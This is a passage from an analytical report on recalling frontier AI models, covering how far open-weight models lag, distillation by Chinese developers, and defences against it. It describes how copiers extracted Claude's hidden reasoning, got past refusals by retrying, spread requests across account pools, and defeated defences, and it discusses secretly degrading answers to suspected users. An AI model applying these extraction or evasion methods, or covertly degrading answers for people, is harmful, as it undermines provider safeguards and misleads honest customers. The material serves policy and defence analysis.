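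It is also impossible to say how much harm the suspension prevented. Anthropic reports finding no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos up to August, including in the first days after release and for at least a month after Fable's return.

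## How soon freely downloadable models catch up

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 48 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, but one pair of models is weak evidence of how long a recall would usually deny people a capability. Researchers have measured the lag across many more models, and most of their estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different tests and count the lag differently.

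### Measuring the lag

To measure the capability lag, researchers pick a score on a test, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, and count the days between their releases. The research organisation Epoch AI uses its own index, the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, fell just short at 149.9, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on 20 April with 151.6. Open-weight models therefore took 256 days, or more than eight months, to match GPT-5.

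The lag looks shorter if it is measured by how long closed models had been ahead of Kimi K2.6 at its release. That was five months (153 days), since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had achieved a higher score on 18 November 2025. GPT-5 was still about as good as any closed model three months after its release, so an open-weight model could take more than five months to match it and still be only five months behind the frontier.

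Epoch asked this second question for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the answers. Because the scores are uncertain, it resampled the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. By this lenient rule, the lag averaged four months. If the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed model, the average would be six months. The six-month figure is more relevant to a recall if the substitute has to be as good as the original, but a slightly weaker model is enough for many purposes.

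### Recent estimates

The newest general estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes books about language models. It put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It runs its own tests and analyses the results much as an examiner would, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

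1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be similar to GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier.

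CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered another Chinese model, which Zhipu had released on 16 June. CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the same model's hacking ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a post on a programmer's blog (yaroslavvb, 2026), compared it with closed models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Including Zhipu's own claim, which CAISI quotes, there are six answers to how far behind this one model is.

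| Source | What it compared | Closest closed model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects together | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

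### Why the answers differ

Public tests make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, whose problems anyone can download, the two were only about four points apart. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind.

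CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, which eases the worry that it picked unflattering ones because it belongs to a government that accuses these developers of copying. Others have also found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Epoch thinks open-weight developers probably tune their models harder for public benchmarks. Models may also have seen the public questions in training. Some public tests have become too easy to show a gap. In CAISI's three sets of competition maths, GLM-5.2 and the leading closed models all scored at least 95 per cent.

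Epoch can only score models that have enough public test results, so it misses some that companies keep to themselves. Freely downloadable models are therefore further behind the best model inside a closed company than the published figures show. This matters little for recalling a model already on sale, since that lag is counted from when customers get it, but it matters more for a model like Claude Mythos 5, which only a few organisations could use.

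Developers also tend to launch an open-weight model as a hosted service and publish the weights later. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The lag is shorter if measured to the launch, but Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model until it published the weights.

It isn't clear whether the general lag is growing. Epoch AI's estimate was three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy group SCSP, shows a similar pattern in the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index. That gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. Raschka's figure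 of 93 days for K3.1 Pro would put the lag back at about three months, if the two methods are comparable.

### Hacking

Among individual skills, the lag is best measured for hacking, where it has shortened. AISI found that open-weight models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 7 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. It also tested them on simulated computer networks, or cyber ranges, which a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the ranges than on the short tasks. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning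 as well as poor hacking.

Other testers get similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports on an Epoch index that covers only hacking. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index in October 2026. A study described in *Import AI 452* rated models by how long a human professional would need for tasks the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. By that measure, the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

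The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best models. The institutes tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

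Moonshot closed most of this gap within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, and AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held". Measured from Mythos 5's release in June to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November, the lag was about five months.

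### Safeguards and biology

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for bypassing refusals. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required it to develop a working attack, apparently because they contained no explicit sign of a malicious purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

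These results are the best case for the safeguards, because the evaluators left them in place, whereas anyone with the weights can remove them.

CAISI tested whether models would answer sensitive biology questions but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its results can't show how far open models lag in biology. GLM-5.2 answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The lag in hacking can't be used as an estimate for biology either, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests. The lag does vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a visual reasoning test that involves assembling IKEA furniture.

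### How much of the catching up is distillation

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. They have ways to catch up besides distillation: they do their own research, read what others publish, and hire people who have learned how other companies work. They also need chips, which US export controls make harder to get.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* groups the options for keeping up with leading AI developers into original research, copying rivals' innovations, and using rivals' models, for example to generate training data. Only original research gives a developer a chance of overtaking the frontier. The other two mainly help it catch up, and only if they help developers with little computing power more than those with a lot. Distillation probably meets this condition, because the company with the best model has no better model to distill.

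Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴. If CAISI is right that the two are about equally capable, DeepSeek reached that level 260 days later with a seventh of the computation. RAND's study of algorithmic insights reported that better techniques had halved the computation needed about every eight months, which would account for a factor of two. Distillation could explain the remaining factor of about three, but so could better data, unusually good research or an error in the GPT-5 estimate.

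The three US security agencies infer from the size of the campaigns that distillation's share is large. SCSP, which wants stronger protection for American models, is more careful. It grants that Chinese engineers have made real advances and says benchmark scores can't separate those advances from the effects of distillation.

People who build open models tend to think distillation's share is small. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that Zhipu's progress was "really not a distillation story". GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, far fewer than K3's 2.8 trillion, yet it beat K3 on many benchmarks and beat Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some. A developer that only imitated those last two models would probably not beat them. But the scores came with Zhipu's own announcement, and open-weight models look best on public benchmarks. Anthropic's claim that Zhipu collected solutions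 to hacking exercises before the release could also be true, since one of a model's skills can come from distillation and most of the others from something else.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* comes from someone at Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on other models' outputs. It argues that Chinese companies could pay experts in China to write the kind of data they get from models, but use models because they are vastly cheaper and less trouble. On this view, cutting off distillation would raise a developer's costs more than it would slow its progress. Sequoia Capital, an investor, also lists world-class researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models among the reasons for China's lead in open models.

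Gavin Leech guesses that 15 per cent of K3's benchmark gains came from distilling Claude. Moonshot released K3 87 days after K2.6, so if progress was steady, that share equals 13 days of work. If the true share was half, it equals about six weeks. Adding even six weeks to the lags that CAISI measured wouldn't come close to doubling them, although a developer that lost this help with every release might fall further behind each time.

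### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct test would be whether the lag grows after American companies tighten access, but a single release can change the lag by months. By Epoch's scores alone, the lag was 255 days the day before Kimi K2.6 came out and 153 days on the day of its release. An effect of two weeks, or even six, would take years of releases to detect.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures. Because Washington is tightening both at once, a longer lag wouldn't show which of the two was responsible. A better test would compare developers that lost access to American models but kept their chips with developers in the opposite position.

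If distillation drives the catching up, open-weight models should lag most in the skills that providers guard, where filters keep copiers from collecting good answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes this argument about K3, which came close to Fable in general ability but did poorly at hacking. The article presents that pattern as support for the accusation against Moonshot.

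Other results don't fit. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. K3.1 Pro also caught up with Mythos 5, whose answers only a few trusted organisations could obtain. Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning, since a computer can check whether an attack on a practice target has worked.

A short lag in a guarded skill would also not rule out distillation if Anthropic is right that better general reasoning carries over to hacking. A copier could then catch up in hacking by collecting answers about ordinary programming.

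The cleanest test of how much a closed model's answers help would be to train the same base model twice, with and without them, and then give both versions the same reinforcement learning. Academics have done this on a small scale. A Chinese developer could do it at full scale but has little reason to publish the result, particularly if the answers made a big difference.

The distinction between the causes may also be fading. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to increasingly use open-weight models as teachers. A developer could then benefit from distillation without contacting an American company, though some of what its model learned might still have come indirectly from Claude or GPT.

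### What the lag means for a recall

A recall denies people a capability only until they can download an equally good model, whether that model came from research, distillation or theft. If nobody has stolen the weights, a recall works for the lag between the closed model's release and the downloadable one's, minus the time the provider took to act. With a lag of four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking in July, a recall two months after release would work for two to five months. A recall after four days would work for almost the whole lag.

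If the US government had never lifted its order of 12 June, the withdrawal of Mythos 5 would have kept that model's level of hacking ability from the public for about five months, until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. For general ability, the delay would have been 45 days. The five months would have been shorter if another company had sold an equally good closed model in the meantime.

People limited to their own consumer hardware would have to wait longer. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. This delay offers some protection against hobbyists working alone, but anyone willing to pay a hosting company can use the large models as soon as the weights are public.

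AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix their systems before everyone else gets the same ability. The fixes also have to reach users in time. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. This worked for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

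## Tests of defences against distillation

To stop distillation, a provider has to tell copiers from customers, which is rarely possible from a single request. A request to fix a bug could come from a programmer or from someone collecting answers to train a model. As Toner told the Senate, distillers use models that companies sell commercially, usually through the same API as everyone else. Clear, correct, well-explained answers are also good training material, so making them less useful to copiers tends to make them less useful to customers. The Frontier Model Forum says this makes it particularly challenging to curb abuse without discouraging legitimate use.

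Providers can make answers less useful for training other models, withhold part of them, mark them so they can recognise a copy later, or act against the accounts that collect them.

### Making answers worse to learn from

In the *DistillGuard* experiment, Jiang compared nine versions of such defences by training a small Qwen model on 10,000 answers from a larger one, the teacher. Some versions had another model paraphrase the answers, some replaced a share of them with plausible wrong ones, and the rest shortened them or removed the working. Jiang assumed a naive copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. The table gives the percentage of problems solved under the strongest version of each defence. The teacher's own score shows how much the defence worsens the answers customers get.

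| Defence | Student, maths | Student, programming | Teacher, maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Free paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the working from the teacher's answers was the only defence that made a large difference to the student model, and it did so only in maths. Wrong answers lowered maths scores by 18 points for the teacher's users and by about one point for the student. Jiang concludes that such defences are generally insufficient.

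The experiment is a weak test, though. The student apparently gained nothing in maths even from undefended answers, so there was little learning for a defence to prevent. The paraphraser was another copy of the student's own base model, which may have made its text unusually easy to learn from. The 12.6 per cent is also odd, because deleting the working after the teacher has finished shouldn't change its final answer. Perhaps the deletion also damaged many of the answers, so the student was partly learning from broken data.

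Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, is more carefully aimed. It changes how the teacher picks each token. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student and estimates, for each possible next token *v*, how much training on it would harm that student. If this estimate is *Δ*(*v*) and the teacher's ordinary probability is *P*(*v*), the provider picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

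*P*(*v*) × *e*^(*λΔ*(*v*))

The number *λ* sets the strength of the defence, and setting it to zero turns the defence off. If two tokens are equally likely and their values of *λΔ* differ by 0.7, the teacher picks the more harmful one twice as often.

In the original test, on school maths problems, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by about 20. Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 problems, but with a slightly more capable copier. The defence left obvious flaws in the text, and cleaning these up before training recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the copier could also ask again after a wrong answer, making twice as many requests, it recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings.

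Whether this counts as breaking the defence depends on the copier's budget. Libon and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a defence works should state how many requests they assume the copier can make, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it control. Control over the API can matter as much as the other two. When the API let the copier choose how the teacher's answer began, the student gained about five more points. Anthropic has removed that option from its newer models, but DeepSeek's API still offers it.

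They also propose, sensibly, that tests should allow a copier at least as many attempts as an honest customer needs, since customers who get a wrong answer will ask again. If the defended teacher gets each problem right 70 per cent of the time, a customer needs 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, attempts per problem. Problems vary in difficulty, which pushes the average up. When allowed this many requests, the copier recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the stronger settings. A stronger defence therefore partly defeats itself, because it gives everyone a reason to make more requests. This depends on the copier recognising wrong answers, which is easy in school maths and much harder for an essay.

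The best published result comes from *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026). After the teacher answers, a second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning so that it still makes sense and reaches the right answer, but students learn poorly from it. The researchers had another model propose instructions for the rewriter, trained stand-in students on the rewritten traces, and used the students' scores to guide the next proposals. Students trained on the rewritten traces solved fewer than 20 per cent of the problems on two maths tests, a loss of up to 61 per cent, and more capable students lost more. Paraphrasing the traces or giving extra weight to their most informative steps made the students even worse.

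The teacher's accuracy went up, by about 22 per cent on the harder test, because the rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes. But the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter had 120 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, and would have to pay to run a second model on every answer. Ma and colleagues tested the defence only against ordinary training on text. A copier who noticed the damage could throw away the reasoning, keep the correct answers, and use them to score a student's attempts in reinforcement learning.

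### Hiding the reasoning

Commercial providers mostly withhold the model's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic let the model reason in full but show customers a summary, so the final answer doesn't get worse as it did in *DistillGuard*. Anthropic says the summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training another model.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces fails as a defence if users can still extract them. Anthropic describes one developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that succeeded in a larger campaign. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds during testing, that method may work every time afterwards, so the share of attempts blocked is a poor measure of how much reasoning gets out.

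Claude's API returns a coded reference to the model's hidden reasoning so that Claude can continue its earlier thinking when a conversation resumes. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a feature it calls preserved thinking, which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning. Changing them was a common way to get Claude to disclose that reasoning. Anthropic hasn't published how much reasoning leaked before and after the change, and the restriction apparently doesn't apply to older accounts.

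A copier may not need the original reasoning traces. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on artificial traces, expanded from answers and short summaries, gave much of the benefit of training on the real ones. If that holds for frontier models, providing summaries instead of traces mainly makes the copier do more work.

### Marking answers to recognise a copy later

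A provider that can't prevent distillation may still be able to use a text watermark to prove that it happened. The provider's software uses a secret key to influence which of several plausible tokens the model writes. The text reads normally, but over many pages it contains slightly more of the favoured tokens than unwatermarked text would. A student model trained on enough of this text learns a weaker form of the same bias.

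Chang and colleagues at Meta developed a way to detect that habit from the suspect model's answers alone. They feed the answers to a small test model and calculate how its weights would have to change to make such answers more likely. They then remove the changes that unmarked models' answers would also cause, and compare the rest with the effects of the provider's key and 999 decoy keys. The real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best match by luck.

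The researchers trained 1,200 student models, built from 24 base models, on watermarked maths answers. At that false-alarm rate, the method detected 79 per cent of the students with the easiest type of watermark, compared with 29 per cent for the previous method. With the hardest type, it detected 45 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent. Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the maths.

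If the odds that a developer copied were even beforehand, a match under the hardest watermark would raise the probability to 99.8 per cent, while no match would lower it only to about 35 per cent. These figures assume that the suspect model resembles the student models in the experiment, and a commercial model may not. Detection of that watermark was no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training answers carried it. Detection also largely failed when the investigators asked about programming, because the student models had been trained on maths. More training on unmarked text could hide the traces of the watermark, though reinforcement learning did not.

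If a student model's weights are public, an investigator can also look for the mark in them. This test still detected most of the students that investigators could no longer identify from their answers, but it used the copier's own training data. A provider that kept its records of a campaign would have much of that data.

According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026. Fable 5 came out in June, so the watermark can't show whether Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

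Ma and colleagues used a different kind of mark, a secret association between a trigger and a response, which they hid in a tenth of the reasoning traces. They then gave students the trigger and checked for the response. With 20 questions they identified at least 99 per cent of the students from each of three base models, with false-alarm rates of 2 per cent or less. Filtering or paraphrasing the traces did not remove the mark and made the students worse at maths.

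In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed the teacher to adopt a visible habit, ending its answers with a follow-up question. Students did the same at 45 to 89 per cent of the teacher's rate. When only about a fifth of the training answers had the question, 16 to 32 per cent of the students' answers still included one, compared with under 2 per cent for students trained on ordinary answers. In a trial with 20 people, the habit didn't noticeably lower their ratings of the conversation.

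The researchers didn't test what happens if the copier edits the answers before training, and it is easy to delete a closing question. Their student models also started as base models, which have no training as assistants and hardly ever ask closing questions. Many commercial chatbots already ask them, so the habit would be much weaker evidence that one of them was trained on another model's answers.

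### Acting on accounts

Thousands of accounts working together may look suspicious even if each request looks innocent. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI tells companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business.

Limits on individual accounts are easy to stay under. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A programming agent that takes 40 steps per task reaches that number in about 21 tasks, so a busy programmer's account could look the same. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day.

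Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. It looks for technical traces of proxy services. It has also trained classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and it strengthened these classifiers when it launched Fable 5. When it is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity.

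These measures have disrupted campaigns, but it is hard to tell for how long. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The advisory says distillers have automated this kind of switch. The campaigns Anthropic reported in September were also much bigger than those it reported in February. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but the earlier bans evidently didn't deter the developers.

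Identity checks should make new accounts more expensive, since a proxy service would need someone who could pass the check for each one. They are less useful against credentials stolen from a real company, because the company may already have passed the check. They don't stop a genuine customer from selling saved transcripts.

Sharing information would help companies deal with campaigns that none of them can see in full. When Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's model and had Claude grade them, Anthropic's records alone would have shown a lot of grading, while the other company's records would have shown a lot of exercises. The advisory recommends comparing activity across model developers, cloud companies and resellers. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House had already promised in April to share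 information about foreign campaigns and help companies coordinate. Lawfare welcomed the quick response but was "underwhelmed" by the specific measures.

### Zhipu's move away from Fable

The clearest field evidence that a defence can work comes from the same Zhipu campaign. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to collect hacking answers from Fable, but Fable's safeguards kept spoiling the results. Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and the other American company's best model, specifically because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker.

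Fable's filter on hacking requests, which Anthropic had built to prevent cyberattacks, stopped Zhipu. Such a filter can protect a skill that the provider is willing to withhold from most customers, but not ordinary programming or general reasoning, which customers pay for and most of the campaigns targeted.

The switch also shows that a copier can go to whichever suitable model has the weakest protection. One of Zhipu's two substitutes was an older Anthropic model, so a company that protects only its newest model may just shift the copying to its previous one. Fable was presumably the better teacher, so Zhipu lost something by switching. But GLM-5.3, the model it was preparing, still became the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index.

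All this is Anthropic's account, and it makes Fable's safeguards look good. But Anthropic admits in the same account that Zhipu went on to use another Anthropic model.

Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offered to the public. Restricting a model to selected organisations may be the best protection against distillation, but the developer loses most of its customers. Moonshot still matched Mythos 5's hacking ability about five months later, perhaps by means other than distillation.

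### Altering answers in secret

The three agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that copying is less useful. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the advice applies to requests a company is highly confident are malicious, and that the company would not tell the user about the change. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that companies would inform legitimate researchers.

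Secrecy is attractive because a copier who gets subtly bad answers may spend weeks training on them, while one who is blocked switches to another account at once. Anthropic seems to have tried something similar. Libon and colleagues report that the leaked source code of Claude Code contained a defence that added descriptions of non-existent tools to some requests, presumably to contaminate the transcripts copiers saved.

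The Next Web points out that every false positive means an ordinary customer gets worse answers without knowing it. These customers can't protect themselves by complaining or going elsewhere, as someone whose account is blocked by mistake can.

A detector could easily flag more honest customers than distillers, because most customers are honest. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90 per cent of distillers but also flags 1 per cent of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and almost 10,000 honest customers. If it flagged only one honest account in 10,000, it would flag about 100 honest customers. The case for altering answers therefore depends on how often detectors flag honest accounts, a rate that no company has published.

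Proxy services make the problem worse. If a company altered every answer sent through a proxy, it would also give bad code or wrong facts to the many customers who aren't training a rival model.

It is also uncertain how much altering answers helps. In *DistillGuard*, replacing 30 per cent of the answers with wrong ones barely affected the student model's maths or programming. A company could alter a larger share of the answers it sends to a few suspected copiers, but subtle changes might do little and large ones are easier to notice. The agencies say that Chinese developers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A copier can run the code it receives, or send the same question through two accounts and compare the answers.

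### What defences can buy

None of these defences has been shown to stop a determined developer from distilling a model that anyone can buy access to. Yang and colleagues go further and say that providers have no practical way to stop people from collecting a model's answers. That may be too pessimistic for narrow skills such as hacking, where Fable's filter did deter a copier, but it fits the record for programming and reasoning.

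Extra cost alone is unlikely to deter a large company. A defence that forced it to collect 1.6 million long reasoning traces instead of 800,000 would add about $100,000 to the cost of copying, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The company may have more trouble getting good questions, working accounts and engineers' time than money.

Delay matters more for a recall, because a copier that collects slowly has less when the provider switches the model off. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train R1's students. If each exchange counts as one sample, a provider that recalled its model after four days would have to stop or spoil about 93 per cent of exchanges to keep a copier working at Alibaba's peak rate below that number. At Moonshot's average of 250,000 exchanges a day, 20 per cent would be enough. Two months at Moonshot's rate would yield 15 million exchanges,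 and the provider would have to stop about 95 per cent. Moderate defences could therefore help considerably against a smaller campaign if the provider recalls the model quickly.

Watermarks provide proof of copying after it has happened, which could support a ban, a lawsuit or sanctions. If the copier only sells access to the student model, that pressure might persuade it to withdraw the model. But investigators can't check for a watermark until they can query the student model. If the copier has published the weights by then, investigators can show where the model came from, but nobody can recall it.

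## What laws and company safety policies assume about recall

Most rules for frontier AI protect the weights file but barely address the answers a model gives. They seem to be based on the assumption that a closed model stays under its owner's control unless someone steals that file.

### Laws on frontier models

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can enforce the rules for such models from 2 August 2026. The detailed security requirements are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign.

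A company that signs the code must protect its riskiest models against theft and unauthorized access. Its plans must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This duty ends only when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so a withdrawn model needs the same protection as one on sale. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one people can already download, which applies the marginal-risk argument, at least to security.

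The code doesn't require anyone to prevent distillation. A lawyer might argue that using fraudulent accounts is unauthorized access, but the detailed measures are mostly about protecting the weights. The code's possible safety measures for open release include giving vetted users access first and initially withholding the weights.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they stop insiders and outsiders from altering or taking "unreleased model weights". The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't mention distillation. It applies to both open and closed developers, but this clause no longer covers a model once the company has published its weights. The framework must also cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, so the law addresses dangers that can arise before release.

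Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model would also count as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This would put safety duties on the distilled model's developer, but would not require the original model's owner to prevent the copying. That version also required security for models within the developer's control, which again leaves out published weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 closely, with a planned start date of 1 January 2027.

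American military rules can also prevent a recall. In June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, it bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government agrees first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* says one aim was to avoid relying too heavily on contractors "with their own agendas". About a week after Trump signed the memorandum, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

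A company that found a dangerous fault in a model the military uses might therefore need permission even to fix it. The Arms Control Association reports that the memorandum and an executive order from the same week also include protections against releasing models with undetected flaws. These protections matter more when a company can't freely withdraw its model.

### Company policies

Company policies tie security to what a model can do. Under the policy Anthropic had when it released Claude Opus 4, a model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or if it could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The requirement applied to the stored weights, whether or not Anthropic had released the model. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping its pledge to stop training more capable models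 if its safeguards fell behind and separating what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for any model that reaches its "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development as well. OpenAI reserved the right to relax these requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

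Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its capability thresholds. Since September 2025 its framework has also called for a review of the safety evidence before the company releases a model that reaches a threshold. For models that could speed up AI research, it also calls for this review before large-scale internal use.

All these thresholds concern what the model itself can do, and none covers what a student model could learn from its answers. So a company can follow its policy, keep its weights safe, and still give someone copying the model 800,000 useful answers in the first week.

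Outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies meet their security commitments. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat security at these companies as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision left to them.

### What Washington has done about distillation

The White House set out its position in an April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum committed officials to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposed no penalties. The Next Web notes that the memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats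 the day after the memorandum to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

Congress has considered tougher measures. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would give the government 180 days to identify who had copied American models and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The government would then publish their names. Officials would have to vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to those on it. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

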